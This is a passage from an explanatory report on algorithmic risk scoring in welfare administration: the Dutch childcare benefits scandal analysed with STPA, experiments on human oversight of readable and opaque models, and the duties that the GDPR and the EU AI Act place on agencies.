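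The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, but this effect shrank as the model received more examples of correct claims from such applicants. The feedback loop therefore did not always increase an indicator's influence. The ministry removed the nationality indicator for childcare allowance in October 2018 and for rent allowance after April 2019.

Debts may have created another feedback loop. In five of the six years from 2014 to 2019, the model for childcare allowance used the number of open claims the authorities had against an applicant, according to the official list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*. If parents with debts had more errors in the training data, a debt raised by mistake would have increased a parent's score and the chance of another check.

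The list harms the mother in the example even without a model. She starts working more hours, needs more childcare and asks for a higher allowance. Her request waits three months for a manual check, and meanwhile she pays for the extra childcare herself.

### A tick that debt collectors misread

The mother cannot repay €9,000 at once. The standard arrangement was 24 monthly instalments, in her case €375 each. Parents who could not afford that could ask for a personal plan based on their income. If she could spare €50 a month, she would pay €1,200 over two years. The tax authority would then take no further steps to collect the remaining €7,800, except that it could deduct money from her benefits for another three years.

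Only people who had acted in good faith qualified for a personal plan. The national debt collection centre was supposed to ask the benefits office whether a parent was to blame for the debt. But the collectors were busy, and according to PwC they sometimes checked the database themselves for a tick in the "1x1" box. The tick meant only that fraud was possible and that the case needed individual handling, but they took it as proof of fraud. A collector who opens the mother's file therefore refuses her request, and she owes €375 a month.

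The benefits office ticked the box for 4,108 people, or 45% of those it registered. About 1,000 of them could not get a personal plan or an agreed debt settlement. PwC thinks it realistic that the tick was the reason in some of these cases, but could not prove it for all of them, since the collectors may have had other grounds.

Enbergs and colleagues call this mechanism mental model misalignment. In the terms of the *STPA Handbook*, the collector's process model is wrong because he believes colleagues have established fraud when they have only recorded a suspicion. The unsafe control action is refusing an affordable plan to a parent who acted in good faith. The data reached the collector intact, so a check for transmission errors would have found none.

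The collectors' shortcut also shows how a map of the control structure can omit what people do. Enbergs describes the collection centre as receiving standard lists from the database without direct access to it, but PwC found that collectors looked people up themselves. An analyst who relied on the official procedure would have assumed that someone in the benefits office answered the question about blame.

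### What a readable model would have shown

The model was hard for outsiders to examine. When parliament asked for it in 2021, the ministry replied that it could not turn the software into readable documents at the push of a button, and sent more than 70 related documents instead. A readable version would have shown MPs and judges that nationality affected the score, a use of nationality that the Dutch data protection authority had already found discriminatory in July 2020. But some of the people involved understood this part of the model and kept it. The officials who built the model had chosen the nationality indicator, partly because of a 2013 case in which a group of Bulgarians had used false addresses to claim benefits. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year and, after the benefits office explained it, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory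 in design but could be in effect.

A reader could also have noticed the indicator for open claims and asked whether the office was counting its own mistakes against parents. The bias in the model's selection was harder to see. In late 2019 officials looked at the 1,000 highest-scoring claims for childcare allowance and found too many single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with an income below €20,000. The ministry says this is partly because people with low incomes receive the highest allowances, but it does not rule out bias. It admits that until then officials had evaluated the model's technical performance and its yields without thinking enough about its purpose and its results as a whole. They could at any time have counted who was in the top 1,000, whether or not they could read the model.

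The other hazards would have remained. People on the monitoring list faced manual checks whatever their score. The divisions would still have used different standards for the database, and the collectors would still have misread the tick. A clearer label or a short instruction might have prevented that error with almost no effort. Understanding the model also would not have changed the law, which probably did the most damage. If the authority had reclaimed only €100 from the mother, the delays and suspicion would still have harmed her, but she would not have needed a payment plan.

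Enbergs's thesis lists 13 specific hazards under the misclassification of citizens. Five concern the models, and only one of those is about the risk models being opaque. Most of the others concern communication between divisions, registration procedures and poor data.

### An analysis made with hindsight

The STPA paper is only about two pages long and dates from years after the scandal. Its three mechanisms build largely on facts in PwC's report, so the paper cannot show that STPA would have found them in 2013. Enbergs acknowledges in the thesis that he chose the case partly because its outcome was known and it was well documented. He considered CAST, Leveson's method for analysing past accidents, which is meant to limit hindsight bias by examining what people knew at the time. He chose STPA instead because he wanted to show officials a method they could use on current systems.

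An analyst in 2013 could plausibly have found at least some of the problems. STPA requires analysts to ask how each controller might misunderstand the information it receives, and a collector could have told them what he thought "1x1" meant. Interviews with staff in each division would also have revealed the different registration standards. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the answers, since politicians were demanding tougher action against fraud.

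A bigger weakness is where the thesis draws the system boundary. Enbergs treats the law as an environmental condition because the designers of a database cannot change it. This makes sense for an engineer at the tax authority, but it excludes the rule on full repayment from the controls that Enbergs tries to improve. Leveson's own model includes the legislature and the courts among the controllers. With that wider boundary, Enbergs could have examined how parliament would find out that small errors were leading to debts of tens of thousands of euros.

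The thesis and the paper both describe the result as a "digital cage". The term comes from the public administration scholars Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, who use it for administrative exclusion caused by how government information systems are built and connected. People lose access to services because of what the records contain, without any official having decided to exclude them. The term fits the mother's case well, since an entry that one division had already closed contributed to decisions in two other offices, and she had no single place to correct it. With STPA, an analyst also looks for the particular action that went wrong and the feedback that could have prevented it. STPA also covers the collectors' mistake, which arose more from how they understood the record than from how the systems were connected.

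### Compensation and missing records

The government finished assessing nearly all applications for compensation by the end of 2025. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that amount. Parents who suffered greater losses can claim more. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, according to Ministerie van Financiën (2026), which expects about 26,000 claims in total. The government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. Under one of the original procedures, this would have taken another ten to twenty years. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for late decisions no longer gave the government an effective incentive to decide on time.

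That month the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The dispute concerns parents who lost their allowance for supposedly failing to answer letters. The government recognised some of them as victims because it could not show that it had sent the letters or carried out an investigation. State secretary Sandra Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, and refused to reassess the parents. She argued that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied.

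The benefits office's files do not reliably show who replied. PwC encountered people who said they had sent in evidence, but the office's systems had no record of it. Of the roughly 2,300 registered people whose documents had demonstrably arrived, about 500 never received an answer.

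## Experiments on whether people catch the errors of a model they can read

Agencies often answer worries about a faulty model by saying that a human decides. That was true of most of the systems described so far. HMRC employees suspended every payment themselves, DUO's staff chose which students to visit, and a caseworker can depart from Avola's advice. EU law also relies on human oversight, as the next section explains. This safeguard works only if the person notices when the model is wrong. A readable model should help, because a caseworker who can see how the model reached a score can compare the reasons with the file. Researchers have tested this idea directly in online experiments. Studies in employment and child protection offices are less direct tests, but they involve real caseworkers and families.

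Automation bias can lead an official to act on a mistaken flag (an error of commission) or to overlook a case because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice is good. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review earlier research on both in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on a machine, while having to answer for their decisions makes them more careful. Researchers found automation bias mostly in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the right answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of human behaviour, where anybody will sometimes be wrong. A benefits office deals with both checkable facts, such as whether a woman earned wages in March,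 and forecasts, such as a risk score for a new applicant.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of readability in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people in the United States online and asked them to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model, which had a fixed multiplier for each feature. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the multipliers and half saw only the prediction. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each flat and, with one exception, the same predictions.

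The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. This worked well for ordinary flats, but the model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, far more than they could plausibly be worth. Participants who saw these multipliers had enough information to spot the mistake.

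Participants who could read the model corrected its errors less than those who had seen only its prediction. The researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, then changed the procedure twice to find out why these participants corrected less.

| Participants | Procedure | Effect of seeing the model's logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | Less correction of the large error |
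| 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| 1,000 | Estimate every price before hearing about the model, then revise | No clear difference |
| 800 | See the prediction, then estimate the price; half also get a warning about unusual flats | Less correction without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The reported test statistics imply that the gap, where it appeared, was about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If people from the two groups were paired at random, the one who had seen the logic would have corrected the model less in roughly 55 to 60 pairs out of 100. The effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what advocates of readable models expect. For a less extreme flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the logic had no clear effect on how far people departed from the prediction.

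The participants had understood the model. Those who saw the two-feature version with its multipliers were much better than the others at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than the others did on ordinary flats, where nearly everyone would have done better to accept them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose information overload as the cause of this disadvantage. In their account, people studying the model's multipliers have less attention left for the flat, so they fail to notice that it has three bathrooms. The disadvantage disappeared when the warning told people to look at the odd combination, which supports this account. The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have already named. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just written down its excessive price when asked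 to guess its prediction. Anchoring cannot fully explain the disadvantage, because it remained in the last experiment, which left out that step.

The number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the large error. This fits the overload account poorly, since eight multipliers should distract people more than two, though the eight-feature version with visible multipliers did produce the worst estimates for ordinary flats. Perhaps a visible rule looks reasonable, so people stop examining the case in front of them. A warning would also help if that were the explanation.

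### Reading a model before using it

The results suggest asking staff for their own judgement before they see the model's and warning them about unusual cases, but neither remedy is easy to transfer to an agency. In a pilot, the researchers asked for an estimate for each flat just before showing the model's prediction. People who saw the simple model's multipliers soon gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the rule. The researchers solved this by collecting all the first estimates before mentioning the model. An agency cannot do that with applications that arrive every week, and its caseworkers may learn the model's rule even if it is faulty.

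Somebody can warn users only if they know which cases the model handles badly. The researchers knew because they had read the multipliers and seen that the model would overprice extra bathrooms. They say the test cases would have been harder to design with an opaque model. The same readable model thus helped people who had time to look for weaknesses and slightly hindered people who were using it to process cases. Rotterdam's developers were in the first group when they noticed the absurd rule about recipients living in Suriname.

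Explanations have also helped in other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on the online forum Reddit, where users followed the rules better when moderators explained why they had removed a post. They also cite a study of Facebook's news feed, in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. The Reddit result is relevant to the letters that agencies send to citizens, because the explanation told people what to do differently. An overseer has the harder task of judging whether the decision was right.

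The house-price experiments leave out much of what makes a caseworker's decision difficult. Participants were members of the public with no training in valuing property. They received a fixed payment of between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and their errors harmed no one. Professionals with more at stake might read a model more carefully.

### Advice that agrees with a prejudice

Officials may also accept a machine's errors about some people more readily than about others. Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following advice because it agrees with a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others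 that it came from a human expert.

Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment confirmed this. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

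The researchers then repeated the design with more than a thousand Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the change of participants or from chance. Their test of automation bias is also narrow. It measures whether people trust a machine more than an expert, so it would not detect people who trust both too much.

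The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals outside government. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well, though the amounts were small, averaging about €4 to €6.

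A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also used a post-hoc explanation technique to show how many points each characteristic had added or subtracted, so a participant could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man.

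The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But the advice still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

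Neither the warning nor the explanation prevented this, although both identified the problem. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever kind they had, so they had a reason to accept advice they knew to be biased. The 13 participants who were interviewed also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The Commission's own summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion but provides little evidence on whether explanations help, because every participant who had an AI also received its explanations.

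### Swiss caseworkers and the fear of a missed forecast

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a more realistic experiment with caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The canton's employment service temporarily introduced a model that predicted how long each new job seeker would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could recognise people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support. The data cover 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers from October 2013 to February 2014. The caseworkers carried out their normal duties and had their usual power to cut people's benefits.

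After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded a personal forecast and impressions such as the job seeker's motivation. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the model's forecast on a display like a barometer. The calculation was opaque, with about 250 variables in each of 12 sub-models, but a forecast of, say, four months is easy to understand. The model's forecasts were also rather inaccurate, missing by 58 to 93 days on average, depending on the sub-model, when the average forecast was about 155 days.

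The caseworkers revised their own expectations in response to the forecasts, but gave the extra attention to the wrong group. When the model predicted a short period of unemployment, they were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and these job seekers found work faster than similar people whose caseworkers had not seen a forecast. The at-risk job seekers the canton had introduced the model to help did not receive the intended increase in support.

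Arni and Körtner think that the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. Swiss employment offices compare results, and supervisors discuss individual cases with their staff. If a client is still out of work after a year, the caseworker can usually say the case was difficult. That excuse is weaker if the forecast on the screen was three months of unemployment. The safest response for the caseworker is to work harder on clients with short forecasts, so that they find work within the predicted time.

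Two findings fit this explanation. When caseworkers had not seen a forecast, they did not put more effort into people they expected to find work quickly, so a general preference for easy cases cannot explain the result. The response was also strongest when the caseworker and the model both expected a short spell of unemployment, which made the target realistic. But the theory about blame is an interpretation, and others might explain the behaviour differently. *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (Arni 2026), the experiment's entry in a public registry, dates from July 2026, more than twelve years after the data were collected, so it could not commit the researchers to a hypothesis in advance.

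If they are right, a more readable model would have changed little. The caseworkers had already made their own forecast first, as the house-price experiments recommend, and they understood the model's forecast well enough to see what it meant for their own position. On a map of the control structure, the canton had drawn an arrow from the model to the caseworker, but in practice the forecast also gave supervisors a standard for judging the caseworker. To redirect the effort, the canton would have had to change how supervisors used the forecast.

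### Child protection workers who disagreed with the score

The most encouraging evidence for human oversight comes from American child protection agencies. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family, which they used when deciding whether to send an investigator. For the families at highest risk, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

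The county later discovered that a software fault had made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some families had received the wrong score. Most of these scoring errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to December 2017. The study was observational, but it showed how trained staff had dealt with errors in real cases that no one could ethically have introduced on purpose.

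Staff compensated for many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases the software had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others. These investigations usually seem to have been justified, since more than half of the underestimated families investigators visited went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families visited in that range.

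Scores that were too high are more relevant to fraud detection, where they lead to investigations of innocent people. The staff handled these errors less well. In the highest score range, but not in the others, they ordered fewer investigations for families with exaggerated scores than for others with the same displayed score. They investigated 66% of all families with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those who had received it by mistake, so having a person make the decision helped the mislabeled families somewhat.

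The figures also do not prove that staff noticed errors in the scores. Staff had heard the call, could look up the correct information in the family's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. They may have reached their own view and given the score limited weight, in which case the children benefited from independent information rather than from scrutiny of the model.

The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but they also think staff might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, making mistakenly low scores harder to catch. The house-price experiments make the second possibility more credible, though hotline staff knew much more about their task than the people guessing flat prices.

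*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children whose families came to the county's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. About 170 social workers took part, in teams of around five that discussed new reports every weekday morning. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child's removal to foster care within two years. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of those cases. The teams knew what information the model used, but the tool did not explain why a particular score was high.

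The children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.10, so the true effect could be very small. The group also had 60% fewer children with extremely poor results on this index. That result is based on about 47 children, the worst 1% of the sample, and the researchers had not announced the test in advance.

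The teams ordered about as many investigations as before, and no more of them for children with high scores, so they did not achieve this by obeying the score. The score summarised a family's history with the agency, which the teams could previously learn only by searching through records, and it did not take the new allegation into account. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score let the teams focus more on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done, but the researchers had to simulate that comparison because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide.

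In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Spinnewijn and Mueller found signs that employment counsellors in Flanders also know things about people's chances of finding work that the risk score does not capture. This supports keeping people in the decision. It is a weaker argument for relying on them to find a model's mistakes, since a counsellor can know something useful about one client and still accept a wrong score for the next.

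### From the experiments to daily work

The field studies in Fribourg and Colorado compared having a prediction with having none, and Allegheny's staff all used the same tool, so none of the three compared a readable model with an opaque one. Direct evidence on readability therefore comes mainly from people outside public agencies. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an analysis of explanations in Sweden's employment service, found few earlier studies of explainability in such services and named only one on how explanations affect caseworkers' decisions.

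Errors are also much more common in experiments than in a well-run office. In the first house-price experiment, the last two of the twelve test flats had an unusual layout. In the invented example of a faulty rule in Avola, each caseworker would come across a wrong refusal only about once every two years. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether people still check carefully after 18 months of correct advice.

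The mistake was also visible in the house-price experiments, because the number of bathrooms appeared on the screen. To discover an outdated record like the one in the Avola scenario, a caseworker has to telephone the applicant or ask for a bank statement, which takes time and may delay the next file. Colorado's teams could read the allegation and discuss it with several colleagues, whereas an official working alone through a list of names has no allegation to read and no colleagues to consult.

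Disagreeing with a model may also be harder at work than in an experiment. Allegheny's staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval, and Avola's users may have to write a justification. None of these studies randomly varied how hard it was to disagree, so they cannot show how much a form or a difficult conversation discourages people from correcting a mistake. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing on human oversight, warns agencies not to assume that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. It also asks for stable, healthy and fair working conditions, which an agency can provide whatever model it uses.

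IFAU's *Prediction versus discretion*, a Swedish project, may answer some of these questions. Its researchers are studying job seekers whom the employment service assigned to caseworkers at random. Some caseworkers depart from the algorithm's recommendation more often than others, so the researchers can estimate whether departing from it helps people find work. They also have the reasons caseworkers gave for each departure.

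An agency could run its own test without waiting for the results. It could add invented files with known errors to its normal workload and count how many its caseworkers catch. Some errors should be detectable from the model's reasons, and others only from a payslip or a telephone call. If caseworkers mostly caught the first kind and missed the second, the agency would know it had to give them more time and better records.

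## What EU law requires: explanations, oversight and risk management

Two European Union laws matter most for systems like those in the earlier sections. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers all automated handling of personal data and restricts decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for those who build and use AI systems, including risk management and human oversight. As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. They might never apply to some of the systems described so far, because the software may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

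### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A country can make exceptions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards. The Dutch GDPR implementation act makes an exception for public tasks, but it doesn't cover decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. When an agency makes a fully automated decision, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

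Having a person take the final step does not always exempt an organisation from these rules, as the EU's Court of Justice made clear in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask about the score, since the lender did not know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

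The Court's reasoning resembles the second step of STPA, which treats software as the controller if caseworkers suspend a benefit after every flag. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to risk profiles, because a flag usually leads to an investigation and only sometimes to a lost benefit. A home visit in which officials count toothbrushes plausibly affects somebody significantly, but a request for one bank statement may not. DUO could also have argued that its staff did not draw strongly on the score, since in 2014 they selected only 5.6% of the high-risk students.

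In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

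DUO could easily have met this standard by telling the vocational student who lived three kilometres from her parents that she scored 66 and would have scored 44 at a university. The counterfactuals for Rotterdam's model, some of which changed up to 70 features, would hardly have been intelligible. Neither explanation would have shown whether the agency investigated some ethnic groups more than others. The GDPR also lets countries restrict the right to information by law, for example to protect inspections.

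### The AI Act's duties and their dates

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. Avola's supplier is a provider and the municipality is a deployer. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had their own models built, so each city would have been both provider and deployer.

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that one entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool that advises on applications fits this description well, but a model that only picks recipients for a home visit fits less clearly, even though its purpose is to find benefits that the agency can revoke.

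Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement, such as a caseworker's, does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. The Act exempts some Annex III systems under strict conditions, but the exemption does not cover profiling, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A risk profile that counts as AI and falls within Annex III is therefore always high-risk.

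| Provision | Who owes what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The agency limits and explains fully automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's knowledge of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than before |
| AI Act, Article 9 | The provider analyses and reduces risks | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
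| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer appoints capable overseers and informs the people concerned | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | A public deployer assesses the effect on fundamental rights | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | Formally applies, with uncertain effect |

Articles 9, 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If a system is already in use in December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, public authorities and their suppliers have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

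As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Another standard, EN 18228, will turn Article 9 into a structured process, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) by VDE, the German engineering association.

The amending regulation leaves it unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. It postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A benefit recipient could argue that Annex III already lists the system used in her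 case, and the agency could reply that no such system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

Some other parts of the Act do apply, including the ban on social scoring, which could affect a risk profile that penalises people for behaviour in an unrelated context. National authorities have had enforcement powers since August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority.

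### Which software counts as AI

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the distinction, but state that no automatic test or complete list can determine which systems meet the definition.

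How easily people can read a model does not affect whether it counts as AI. Rotterdam's model of 500 trees and Amsterdam's model of 15 curves were both trained on labelled past cases, and the guidelines give fraud detection trained on labelled data as an example of AI.

The three-rule profile is probably outside the definition of AI. DUO's officials wrote the points tables themselves, and the guidelines exclude systems that follow fixed human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling. They also exclude "classical heuristics", meaning problem-solving rules based on experience. The guidelines do count early medical expert systems as AI, and a lawyer could argue that DUO's tables encode expert knowledge in the same way. But DUO's software only looked up numbers, added them and multiplied, so the argument is not very convincing.

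The answer could change if an agency derived the same points from past cases by logistic regression. Learning from labelled data suggests that the system is AI, but the guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This exclusion may cover every ordinary regression model or only software that speeds up such calculations. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as always predicting a historical average. Read literally, this would exempt a risk model from the Act if its predictions were no better than those of such a rule.

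The rule engine, Avola, is the hardest system to classify. People wrote all of its rules, which suggests that it is outside the definition. But the guidelines include expert systems and deductive engines, and mention "chaining", in which a program uses the conclusion of one rule as input for the next. The amending regulation also lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the AI technologies that certification bodies may assess. An engine that looks up an answer in a four-row table resembles ordinary data processing. One that first concludes from household data that an applicant has a partner, then uses that conclusion to work out her income limit, looks more like logical inference. Lawyers would need to know how Avola works internally to classify it, but the classification doesn't change the loss to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

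Robodebt's averaging formula is almost certainly outside the AI Act. The scheme's central step was to divide a year's earnings by 26, and the guidelines treat software that calculates an average from survey data as basic data processing. An EU agency could therefore repeat the Australian scheme without using anything the Act regulates.

### What the law requires of simple software

The GDPR applies to all three systems because it does not depend on a definition of AI. Agencies must keep personal data accurate, correct mistakes on request and carry out a data protection impact assessment when their processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. An EU agency would struggle to defend averaged earnings as accurate for a fortnight in which somebody earned nothing, so the duty of accuracy covers a hazard in the arithmetic that the AI Act would not. It is less effective against an outdated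 record of somebody's savings, because the person can ask for a correction only if she knows what the record contains.

Equality law also applies regardless of the technology used. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas that include social protection and education. It does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, which other rules govern. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. To establish such facts, DUO's students would have needed statistics by origin, which individual claimants do not have.

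The Digital Omnibus lets agencies collect such statistics in more cases. Its new Article 4a allows providers and deployers of AI systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under conditions such as strict access controls and deletion afterwards. For most systems, it creates no duty to look for bias. It also covers only AI, so an agency with a handwritten points table would need another legal basis.

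Administrative law comes mainly from the member states. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, an agency must gather the relevant facts carefully, weigh the interests involved and give reasons for its decision. In a 2017 case about software for calculating nitrogen pollution, the Council of State ruled that authorities must also publish, on their own initiative, the choices, data and assumptions behind such a program. A court could apply this reasoning to a benefits rule engine whether or not the engine counts as AI.

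The Dutch act also requires agencies, in many cases, to hear people before deciding against them. But an agency may skip this step for a financial decision if the person can object afterwards and the agency can then fully undo the consequences. If the agency assumes that a back payment does this, it will overlook harm that occurs in the meantime, such as a household being unable to pay its rent.

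### Informing people and overseeing the system

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that officials make based on an AI system's output. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, requires the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". For the woman whose employer mistyped an identification number, those elements should include the stranger's wages, which would show her what to contest. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. In an opinion piece, the research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have a limited effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent. Article 86 applies only after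 a decision, so it cannot prevent an agency from stopping a payment too early.

Another hazard in Rotterdam was that recipients did not know about the model, and Article 26 would have helped with this. It requires deployers to inform people that they are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system, as quoted by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic. A general notice to all 30,000 recipients might satisfy this duty, but recipients would not learn from it whether the model had selected them.

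The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (text in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias "asymmetric".

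In the experiment with human resources and banking professionals, a warning about discrimination did not prevent it, which suggests that awareness is a weaker safeguard than authority or support. Authority and support are closer to what a caseworker needs to correct an error, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. For example, it sets no maximum number of files per caseworker and does not stop deployers from requiring a form only from caseworkers who disagree with the system.

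### Article 9 and STPA

Article 9 comes closest to a legal duty to carry out hazard analysis. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep the analysis up to date throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable. Providers must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those they cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. An analyst using STPA would agree with much of this, especially putting design changes before warnings.

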